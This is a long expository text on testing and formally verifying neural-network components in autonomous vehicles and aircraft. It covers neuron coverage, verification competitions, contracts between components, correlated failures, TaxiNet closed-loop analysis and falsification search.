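In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether test sets with higher neuron coverage are better. They used eight networks, for handwritten digits, small photographs and steering, and two standard methods of producing adversarial examples. They modified each method by adding a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. By varying the term's strength, they produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images in total.

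Harel-Canada and colleagues found a strong positive link between neuron coverage and finding defects in only 2 of their 64 results, and a negative link in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural (44 negative results, 1 strong positive) and sometimes pushed the networks' answers towards particular labels (21 negative, 3 strong positive). The result for defects may come partly from the study's design, since an attack that must also activate idle neurons has less freedom to fool the network. The study also counted only successful adversarial attacks as defects. The researchers report correlation, not causation, and warn mainly against using coverage as the goal when generating tests. They add that code coverage may not predict defects well in ordinary software either.

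Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoided both problems by using natural images, with five networks and four datasets. They also counted faults more carefully, grouping similar errors and counting each group as one fault, because a hundred misread images may all have the same cause. They found no correlation between the established coverage measures and the number of faults. A measure of how varied the images are did better, with more varied sets revealing more faults. This measure does not use the network being tested. It describes each image by a list of visual features, treats the lists as arrows in space and calculates the volume they span, which grows as the images become less alike.

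According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), adversarial examples are spread throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural images are very sparse in it. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find errors whether or not it raises coverage, which probably explains the positive results in earlier work.

Newer measures have problems too. A prominent one from 2023, neural coverage, uses the variance of the neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this variance can fall when tests are added. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the total, but that makes the result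 depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images twenty times, the value differed by up to 10.42% between runs. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) finds that current coverage measures often correlate only weakly with error detection, and that measures of the network's uncertainty better identify the images it will get wrong. Variety and uncertainty are sensible ways to choose which images to label next, but neither provides a finite list of things to test and a reason to think the list is complete, as MC/DC does for hand-written code.

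### How many tests would fill the space

A test result can still cover nearby inputs if engineers know how fast the component's output can change. Let the output f be a safety score, where anything above zero is acceptable, and scale each of the d input variables to run from 0 to 1. A Lipschitz constant L limits the rate of change, so that if no variable changes by more than r, the output changes by at most L × r. Suppose every test returns a score of at least m, the safety margin. Any input whose variables all differ by less than m/L from those of some tested input must then score above zero, because the output can't fall by m over so short a distance.

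Each test thus covers a cube with sides of length 2m/L, and filling the whole space takes about (L/2m)ᵈ cubes. For L = 10 and m = 0.5, the sides are 0.1 long, so the testers must test every combination of ten values per input.

| Number of inputs | Tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 billion years |
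| 3,072 (a 32 by 32 colour image) | 10³⁰⁷² | – |

Unlike the 3/p rule, this bound depends on the number of inputs, but filling the space with cubes rules out the failures that the 3/p rule leaves room for. Testers who know only L and m can't use substantially fewer tests, because any gap between the cubes is wide enough for the score to drop to zero and recover.

The method looks practical for five inputs if L is known. L has to hold in the worst case, so testers can't estimate it by taking the steepest change they see in a sample of inputs. They can calculate a safe value from the weights by multiplying the maximum amplification of each layer, but the result is usually far larger than the true value. Doubling L multiplies the number of tests by 2ᵈ for d inputs, which is 32 for five inputs and 1,024 for ten.

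The bound also requires a positive margin m, which a vision network can't maintain everywhere. The network has to switch from "bus" to "no bus" somewhere, and its score for either answer passes through zero near the switch. The bound can therefore apply only inside regions where the answer should stay the same.

None of this is practical for images. Road scenes are a tiny fraction of all possible images, most of which look like random noise. But weather, light, traffic and the shapes of vehicles must make road scenes vary in more than 20 independent ways, and even 20 would put the testers on the fourth row of the table. They would also need a way to list the scenes, which nobody has.

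### Who decides whether the answer was right

Running 10 billion tests is of little use without an oracle, a way to tell whether each result is correct. The requirement for the hand-written bus rule gives the right answer for every input, but somebody has to look at a camera image to determine the right answer for it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the lack of a reliable oracle one of the overarching challenges in testing learned systems, and the problem gets worse when testers use software to generate millions of images.

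Metamorphic testing gets round this by comparing the network's answers to related inputs. If the network reports a school bus in a picture, it should still report one after the testers darken the picture slightly or add light rain. Testers can spot a disagreement between the two answers without knowing which is right. DeepTest, an early tool for testing steering networks, allows the squared error on an altered image to be at most λ times the mean squared error on the originals, with λ chosen by the tester. If the mean squared error is 4 square degrees and λ is 5, the tool accepts a squared error of up to 20, or about 4.5 degrees of steering. Lowering λ catches more real errors but raises more false alarms.

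The method misses cases where the network makes the same error in both pictures, so a network that labels the bus as a parked lorry each time will pass. The relation may also be wrong, since enough added fog will hide a bus from anyone. Choosing good relations requires knowledge of the roads as well as the software.

In differential testing, several networks trained for the same job serve as each other's oracle. *DeepXplore* altered the lighting in images until one of three steering networks disagreed with the others, and it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network from 2,000 starting images. Differential testing can only reveal errors that the networks don't share. Butler and Finelli's objection to separately written programs applies at least as strongly here, because networks trained on the same recordings may well make errors on the same scenes.

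### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region. The verifier either finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons is enough to show how this works. The neurons output a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), and the network outputs y = a − b. The claim is that y never exceeds 0.6.

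The verifier starts with rough limits. Since x lies between 0 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5. These limits allow y to be as large as 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the claim. But a is 1 only when x is 1, and then b is 0.5, so a = 1 and b = 0 never occur together. To rule this combination out, the verifier splits the problem according to whether the second neuron is on. If x is at most 0.5, that neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is above 0.5, the neuron is on and y = x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. Together, the two cases prove the claim for all the infinitely many values of x.

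Real verifiers do the same on a larger scale. The leading ones bound each neuron's value with linear formulas in the inputs, which are tighter than plain ranges, and split into cases only where the bounds are still too loose. Each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier with hundreds of undecided neurons may never finish.

A theoretical reason for this is that deciding whether a ReLU network has a given property is NP-complete, as Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates the difficulty by translating 3-SAT problems, a hard type of logic puzzle, into small ReLU networks. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle all cases in time polynomial in the size of the network, though NP-completeness alone does not show that the worst cases must take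 exponential time.

Worst cases needn't be typical, and the history of ACAS Xu is encouraging. This system warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions and advises them how to turn. A research version uses 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers wrote ten properties for the networks. One is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

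Checking these properties on the relevant networks gives 186 verification problems. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on each, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample gives engineers a specific encounter to study, and they may conclude that the network is at fault or that the property was too strict. A proof covers only the network's advice, and whether an aircraft following that advice avoids a collision depends on the whole control loop.

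SobolBox, a one-person entry in the same competition, tests a network without looking inside it. It samples inputs evenly, then searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs. It found 42 of the 47 violations in the five-input ACAS Xu networks, but only 203 of 662 on a benchmark with 30 inputs. A simple search that follows the network's gradients found all 662, so looking inside the network can help a great deal even before anyone attempts a proof.

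### How far the proofs reach

The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams, and the 2026 results list thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The second-place tool settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI system write it in two months.

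The total of 94% may somewhat overstate what current tools can do, since a set of problems enters the main track only if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. Size alone no longer determines whether a network can be verified. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. Newer designs are harder to verify. The winner settled 123 of 200 problems on vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition. The competition's versions are small, with about 70,000 weights, and label only around 60% of their test images correctly.

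Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes the network less accurate. One such network in the competition labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% of the images keep their correct label when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. For a limit of 8/255, which is still hard to see, the corresponding network labels only 57% correctly, which is too low for a component that decides when to stop for school buses, and the proven share falls to 35%.

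The programs that produce these proofs can also be wrong. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. But the organisers can catch a false proof only if some other tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer in the car rounds its results, so a proof may not hold for the network running in the car. Ladner and colleagues would like every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

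Faster computers and better algorithms will probably ease these limits, but they will not help engineers decide what to prove. Engineers can write properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, involves estimating how much life is left in an aircraft part. Nobody knows the right answer for each set of sensor readings, but engineers know which way the estimate should move when certain readings change. Seven tools settled all 62 of the benchmark's problems, in effect checking a metamorphic relation over a whole region of inputs instead of at a few points.

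For camera images, the usual property is that the label stays the same when the pixels change a little. If each of an image's 3,072 pixel values can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, a single proof covers 3³⁰⁷² images, or more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰, but they all look like the same photograph. The proof doesn't extend to a picture taken a moment later, when a bus is a metre closer and every pixel has changed. One benchmark, for networks that recognise objects indoors, covers camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 problems.

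Some researchers try to describe larger changes by putting a second network in front of the first. They train a generator to draw the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier then treats the generator and the vision network as one network with five inputs, and checks that the estimated distance stays close to the true one. In the 2026 competition, tools settled 20 of 21 such problems, 8 with proofs and 12 with counterexamples. This approach makes the problem small enough to manage and puts it in terms an engineer can understand. But the proofs apply only to the images that the generator draws, and nobody has proved that these include everything a real camera will record.

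The vision component's specification was to report every school bus with flashing lights from at least 40 metres away, and none of these properties is equivalent to that. Anyone who could define the set of all images that contain such a bus would already have a program for recognising one and wouldn't need to train a network.

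## Combining components: why the test effort has no precise bound

Even if the car's vision component reported every stopped school bus from at least 40 metres away, the car would still need a planner that responds to the report and brakes that carry out the planner's commands. Testers would like to check the three components separately and combine the results. They can often do this with conventional components, because each comes with a precise description of the behaviour that the others depend on.

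### How contracts keep the tests additive

A contract is a component's promise about its outputs, given stated assumptions about its inputs. The car might have these three:

- **Vision:** on a dry road with a clear view, report every stopped school bus at least 40 metres before the car reaches it.
- **Planner:** after such a report, command braking at 3 metres per second squared within half a second.
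- **Brakes:** on a dry road, slow the car at the commanded rate or faster.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for joining contracts: two components can be combined if the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the next. They do here, because the car needs about 37 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour, including the half-second delay, which leaves 3 metres to spare.

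Suppose the vision component has 1,000 classes of input and the planner has another 1,000, made up of different speeds, road layouts and reports. If the contracts are exact, testers need 2,000 tests, 1,000 per component, plus some interface checks (for example, that both components measure distance in metres from the same point on the car). The planner's testers don't need to know whether a report came from a sunny or a shaded street, because the contract guarantees that reports are equally good in both cases.

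This shortcut fails if the contracts aren't exact. For example, low sun might make the vision component's reports flicker, and the planner might handle this on a straight road but not on a bend. Any of the 1,000 visual classes could then interact with any of the 1,000 planning classes, so there could be up to a million combinations to test. At one minute per test, 2,000 tests take 33 hours and a million take almost two years. Adding a third component with 1,000 classes raises the totals to 3,000 tests with exact contracts and up to a billion without them.

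Conventional testing handles the remaining risk with a limited set of integration tests. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on AI systems that plan and act over many steps, and describes a "decomposition mismatch" in such systems. They often fail because of how planners, memory, tools and users interact, so evidence about single components no longer supports claims about the whole system.

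### Why a learned component has no exact contract

Both the assumptions and the guarantee in the vision component's contract cause trouble. Engineers cannot define "a clear view" in pixel values, just as they cannot define a school bus that way, and the network may depend on other conditions that nobody thought to list. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because a test score of 99% is an average over a set of images, while the planner has to act on one particular image.

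Engineers can write the score into the contract as a probability. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, whether or not their failures are related. Three components at 99% each therefore give at least 97%. The arithmetic is valid, but the probabilities apply to a particular mix of situations. If the car moves to a foggier city, the 99% figures may no longer be true, and the 97% calculated from them may not be either.

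The million combinations are not a firm upper limit either, because they assume 1,000 equivalence classes for the vision component, and a neural network has none. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) therefore gave up on exact guarantees in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* and called for a formal method of deriving statistical guarantees for the system from those for its components. Such a method has to account for failures that coincide and for commands that alter later inputs.

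### When two components fail together

Engineers often add a second component to catch the failures of the first. Suppose the car has two vision networks, each of which misses one bus in 1,000, and it fails to stop only if both miss the same bus. It then fails to stop for one bus in a million if the networks' misses are independent, but for one in 1,000, the same as with a single network, if they miss exactly the same buses.

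Conditions that are difficult for both networks push the true rate of joint failure towards the worse end of the range. If one bus in 100 appears in fog, and each network misses one in ten of those but none in clear weather, then each network misses one bus in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses within the fog are independent, both miss the same bus with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate that full independence would give.

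In general, if each network fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, they fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 0.001, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the probability of joint failure compared with independent failures. In the fog example, the correlation is about 0.1.

| What the testers assume | Claim about both networks missing a bus | Tests needed, with no failure |
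|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | at most 1 in 1 million | 3,000 of each network |
| Nothing about dependence | at most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 of either network |
| Nothing about dependence | at most 1 in 1 million | 3 million of the pair |

(Strictly, two separate claims at 95% confidence hold together with only about 90%. Testing each network 3,700 times restores the 95%.)

Assuming independence reduces the number of tests needed from 3 million to 6,000. But Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because ruling out correlations as small as 0.001 would take millions of tests of the pair.

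Experience with conventional software gives little reason to assume that components fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently.

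Networks that share training data are likely to share weak spots, and fog is a real example. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested an object detector on a large public collection of driving images. The detector found 65% of the people in clear daylight but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Using different kinds of sensor is more promising because radar and cameras have trouble in different conditions, but testers still have to check for conditions in which both fail.

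### Commands that change the test data

Suppose a planner learns to drive by imitating a person, and testers find that it chooses the wrong action in one of 10,000 recorded situations. The recordings contain only situations that the person's driving led to. When the planner drives, its first mistake may put the car closer to the kerb than the person ever went. The planner has no examples from there, so the error rate from the recordings no longer applies. It is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar.

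Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how mistakes can accumulate over a run. Let ε be the error rate in situations the expert reaches and T the number of decisions in a run. The expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to εT if the controller recovers quickly from each one, but the bound is εT² if it never recovers, because a mistake can occur at any of T decisions and lead to up to T more.

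At ten decisions a second, a run of 100 seconds has T = 1,000. With ε = 1/10,000, linear growth gives 0.1 mistakes per run and the quadratic bound allows 100. The exact worst case is about 48, because the first mistake comes halfway through the run on average. To expect no more than one mistake per run under linear growth, testers must show that ε is at most one in 1,000, which takes 3,000 error-free test decisions. Under quadratic growth, they must show that it is at most one in a million, which takes 3 million.

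More recent theory has moved the bound in both directions. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth can be avoided under certain conditions. Ross and Bagnell start from a given error rate per decision, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how many complete demonstrations the learner needs. Each demonstration helps with the entire run if one fixed network makes all the decisions, can represent the expert's behaviour, and learns from an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run then need not increase with the run's length, so the total cost grows only linearly.

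*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie, 2025) describes a much worse case, in which actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, and a learned controller almost never matches them exactly. The paper proves that for some systems any smooth, deterministic imitator can end up with errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the machine damps out disturbances. For example, a deviation of one centimetre that grows by 10% at each decision exceeds 100 metres after 100 decisions. The result does not cover imitators that behave less smoothly, or training data spread widely enough around the expert's path.

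The growth therefore depends on properties of the machine, the expert and the training data. Testers may not know these properties, and they cannot tell from a score on recorded driving which bound applies. They can get representative data by letting the learned planner drive, but those data represent only that version of the planner, because retraining changes which situations it gets into.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to safety

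Many mistakes are harmless. Suppose the vision network misses the bus in 1% of images, the car takes ten images a second, and the bus is in view for five seconds. Suppose the planner fails only if the network misses the bus in five consecutive images. If the misses are independent, this happens for about five buses in a billion. If the misses all come from one bus in 100 with unusual paint, which the network never recognises, the car fails to stop for one bus in 100. The network's accuracy is 99% in both cases, but the car's failure rate differs by a factor of about two million.

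A case study of a taxiing aircraft shows a similar effect with measured errors. Boeing developed an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A simple controller then steers left, right or straight ahead.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each error. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right". They turned these counts into probabilities and combined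 them with the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves. This produced a Markov chain, a model in which the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. Standard software can then calculate the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees.

The published tables and rules are simple enough to work through by hand for a single decision:

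| True state of the aircraft | Network gets position right | Network gets heading right | Controller turns the aircraft back | Controller turns it further, past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line, pointing left | 37% | 96% | 97% | under 0.01% |
| Right of the line, pointing right | 66% | 52% | 76% | 3.7% |

On the left side, the network's position estimates are wrong most of the time. Its usual mistake there is to place the aircraft on the line, which still leads to the correct command when the aircraft is pointing left, because it needs to turn right in either position. On the right side, the position estimates are better, but the aircraft is hundreds of times more likely to turn too far because heading errors are more common and more harmful there. Accuracy is therefore informative only when considered together with the controller's rules and the aircraft's state.

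### What the TaxiNet tables assume

Replacing the network with a table makes the network's size irrelevant to the analysis. Păsăreanu and colleagues' software analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. But the method requires the images to be independent samples of what the aircraft will encounter, and the mix of conditions to stay fixed.

It also requires enough images for every kind of error, including the rare ones. In 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, the network never output "right", so the model gives this error a probability of zero. By the 3/p rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Substituting that value raises the chance of turning too far on the left side from under 0.01% to about 0.1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but they had to leave out errors that never appeared in the data, and the calculation could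 not get past four steps in two hours.

Changes in lighting break the assumption of fixed conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and made a table for each. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. The researchers then calculated the worst-case chance that an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time would stray too far from the line over two stretches of 20 steps.

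| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table from all images | 30.7% |

The combined table gives a figure ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. It also treats the lighting as if it were chosen afresh at every step, but a real aircraft in the dark usually stays there and keeps making the same kinds of error.

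Watson and colleagues can join stretches because their method records the state in which each one ends. Their second case study, a simulated model racing car, shows why this is necessary. The worst-case chance of failing was 33.8% on a track with four left turns, but 51.4% on a track with a right turn, two straights and only one left turn. A track with four straights gave no failures. A tester who scored each type of segment separately and added up the results would rank the first two tracks in the wrong order. Presumably the car leaves the straights in a position that makes the left turn harder.

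They prove a simpler rule for long journeys where the order of conditions is unknown. If every stretch has an error probability of at most ε and always ends in a condition acceptable as the start of the next, then k stretches have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1%, the error probability over a hundred stretches could be as high as 63%. The rule gives a definite bound for a journey of any length, but the bound is useful only if each stretch is very safe.

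To handle a move to a new environment, Peper and colleagues replace each probability in the table with an interval. For an aircraft pointing left, the network labelled 91 of 2,101 images "straight", so a 95% interval for that error would run from about 3.5% to 5.2%. They calculate the worst case over all the intervals, then use data from the new environment to estimate the chance that its true probabilities lie inside them. They might conclude, for instance, that there is a 90% chance that the model fits the new airport and that, if it does, the aircraft stays safe in at least 99% of runs. The chance that the model fits falls as the new airport becomes less like the old one. Testers still have to collect data at the new airport, but they no longer have to assume that the old results apply there.

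The calculation can also run in reverse. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first assumes that TaxiNet can make any error, then derives which errors it must avoid for the aircraft to remain safe. These requirements form a contract for the network, based on what the rest of the system needs. Watson and colleagues object that such contracts provide no measure of safety when the network breaks them, as a real network sometimes will.

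### Proofs about the whole loop

Some researchers try to prove that the loop is safe for every starting point, rather than estimating error rates. The proof begins with a small region of possible states, such as a car 40 to 41 metres from an obstacle at 13 to 13.5 metres a second. A verifier calculates limits on all the images the camera could take from those states, then on all the commands the network could give, and then on all the states the car could reach a moment later. It repeats this until the car has stopped or the region includes a collision. The limits are always slightly too wide, and the excess builds up from step to step, so the verifier may fail to rule out a collision that could never happen.

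As in the proofs about a vision network alone, a learned image generator has to stand in for the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image for each state, which keeps the proof manageable. But the camera on a car 40 metres from a bus can capture many different images, depending on the light. The paper tests its approach on a simulated braking system and three simple control games.

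*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains an image model with separate inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. On an emergency-braking problem with greyscale images, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided. Using the same image model as that verifier, the paper's procedure settled all of them, either proving a region safe or finding an unsafe run within it. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it settled more than 80% using the new image model.

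This is rapid progress, and for these problems it replaces an open-ended test campaign with a calculation that finishes. But the guarantee is still only as reliable as the image model, and the braking scene is far simpler than a street with parked lorries, pedestrians and a school bus. No comparable image model exists for such a street.

### Mixing proofs, tests and assumptions

A whole car will probably need several kinds of evidence. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines them. The user divides a system into components, gives each one a contract, and supports each contract with a mathematical proof, a set of simulated tests or an outside assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool checks the proofs and calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement. When it combines two components with lower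 limits p₁ and p₂, it uses p₁ + p₂ − 1, which does not assume that they fail independently.

The first case study is a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. It has three distance sensors and uses the middle reading. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the middle reading must be accurate whatever the camera reports, because it either comes from one of the two accurate sensors or lies between their readings. The researchers' proof of this covered 35% of the situations in their model, so they could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%.

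After eight hours of simulation, the tool guaranteed that the car would keep its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole car without dividing up the situations guaranteed 91.55%, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. In a second study, of a drone flying along a wall in wind, proofs covered 53% of the situations. The guarantee after eight hours was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% when the situations were not divided up.

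Proofs covered about half of the drone's situations, so the limit on its failure rate fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%. In general, if proofs cover all but a share q of the situations, testers need about 3q/p failure-free tests instead of 3/p. Cutting the number of tests a thousandfold would therefore require proofs for 99.9% of the situations, and the remaining ones are likely to be those in which the sensors have no guarantees.

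The results depend on the assumptions that the manufacturers' guarantees are true, that the different pieces of evidence are independent, and that the simulated situations occur as often as they do in reality. The researchers leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. In the car study, they also assume that the brakes meet their contract at least 99% of the time, so more sensor testing could not raise the guarantee for the car above 99%. More importantly for learned controllers, the simulated camera returns the true distance plus a little random noise. A real network can miss a vehicle completely, and the study does not show how the method would perform then.

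Writing proofs used to be a serious obstacle to work of this kind. The researchers wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took a long time. For the drone, they used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, which produced proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. A separate program checks every proof, so an error by the AI can't produce a false guarantee. It is quickly becoming easier to prove a contract, but not to find out whether its assumptions are true on the road.

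### A separate contract for each situation

Herd and colleagues' method, CUBICS, works with a real network and makes its contract more detailed. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and counts successes and failures separately in each. After r successes and s failures, it estimates the chance of success as (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which starts at one half and moves towards the observed success rate as evidence accumulates. If the situation is uncertain, the method divides each result between the possible situations according to their probability. For example, a success when rain is 80% likely counts as 0.8 of a success in rain.

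Across all conditions, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. The count includes distant and half-hidden people, so this is not the rate at which a car would detect someone stepping out in front of it. The large sample makes the overall figure look very precise, but the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk, (5 + 1)/(22 + 2) or 25%, is very uncertain because the sample is small. The data contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. An ordinary success rate would be 0%, but CUBICS gives 33% with a warning that it rests on almost no evidence. Engineers can respond by collecting more data on fog or by forbidding the car to drive in it.

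Testing is difficult because there are so many situations. Ten conditions with three values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049 combinations. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 in every combination would take 177 million failure-free tests, and some combinations may hardly ever occur. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy to reduce their number. They assume a constant failure rate within each situation, although people in dark clothing at night may be much harder to detect than others. If engineers split the situation further to allow for this, the number of tests rises again, and there is no rule for when to stop. The method also can't account for conditions that nobody included.

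CUBICS has so far produced contracts for one component at a time. In principle, the vision component's contract could supply the assumptions for the planner's contract, but Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work.

### Systems that use foundation models

Some newer robots and vehicles use foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad collections of text, images or actions. A single model may recognise objects, interpret a traffic rule and suggest what to do next, so testers have fewer places to attach a contract. In an agenda published in October 2026, Zheng and colleagues advise against giving such models direct control of a machine. They propose having the model fill in an explicit description of the scene, listing objects, positions and uncertainties. Separate planning software, which engineers can analyse, would then work from that description.

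Each step then needs its own check. Engineers would verify the components' contracts, the interfaces between them and every translation from one form of data to another. Translations need particular care because if the model leaves a pedestrian out of its description, the vehicle can hit the pedestrian even when the planner works perfectly. Zheng and colleagues also want components to be able to output "unknown", so that a doubtful detection does not reach the planner as a fact.

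If engineers can show that a new model keeps the same contracts, interfaces and translations, they might not have to retest the whole system. But they would again face the problem of showing that a learned component meets a contract, and the agenda lists combining different kinds of evidence as an open research problem. It proposes starting with small tasks whose results a program can check, then moving on to whole systems, and leaving direct verification of general-purpose models until much later.

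### Which parts of the effort have a bound

Testers can always treat the car as a single box and apply the 3/p rule to all the components running together. For a claim of at most one missed bus in 1,000, the 3,000 failure-free approaches are enough whether the car has three components or thirty. These tests automatically include shared failures and the effects of earlier commands.

The drawback is that every new version of the car must be tested from scratch. If the makers release a new vision network every month, they need 3,000 new approaches each time, or 36,000 a year, unless they can show that the change does not affect the rest of the car. They could show this with exact contracts. Engineers can write such contracts for the hand-written planner and the brakes, and the effort is then the sum of the tests for each component and interface. The effort also has a bound for a closed loop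 with a few variables and a trustworthy image model, because a verifier can check every starting state.

Testers cannot calculate the total test effort for the car from tests of its parts, because they cannot bound the number of situations they need to define for the learned vision component. Once they have defined a situation and can sample it, they can bound the effort of measuring the component's average failure rate in it.

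## Using simulation and failure search to cut the test burden

Testing each new version of the car on 3,000 approaches to a school bus takes about four months at an hour per approach. A simulator can run the same software on a virtual street, using hundreds of computers at once. It can also stage events that are too dangerous to stage on a real road, such as a child running out from behind the bus.

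In scenario-based testing, testers put a vehicle into representative and safety-critical traffic situations. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) contrasts this approach with counting miles. Testers can use the scenarios for falsification, which searches for a situation in which the car violates a requirement, or for failure-probability estimation, which measures how often the car would violate it in ordinary use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate tasks, and success at one provides little information about the other.

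### Searching for a failure

In falsification, testers start with a scenario and set a range for each of its adjustable parameters. For the school bus, these might be the car's speed, the distance at which the vision component reports the bus, the road's grip and the delay before the brakes act.

They then turn the requirement into a robustness score, which is positive when the car meets the requirement, negative when it doesn't, and close to zero for a near miss. For "the car never reaches the bus while its lights are flashing", the score can be the smallest distance between them during the run. If the car is travelling at 13.4 metres a second, gets the report at 40 metres and brakes at 3 metres per second squared after t seconds, the score in metres is

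40 − 13.4t − 13.4² / (2 × 3).

Delays of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 seconds give scores of 3.4, 2.0 and 0.7. A pass-or-fail oracle would report three passes, but the scores show that longer delays bring the car closer to the bus. An optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest score, would therefore try 0.8 seconds next. That delay gives a score of −0.6, so the search has found a failure.

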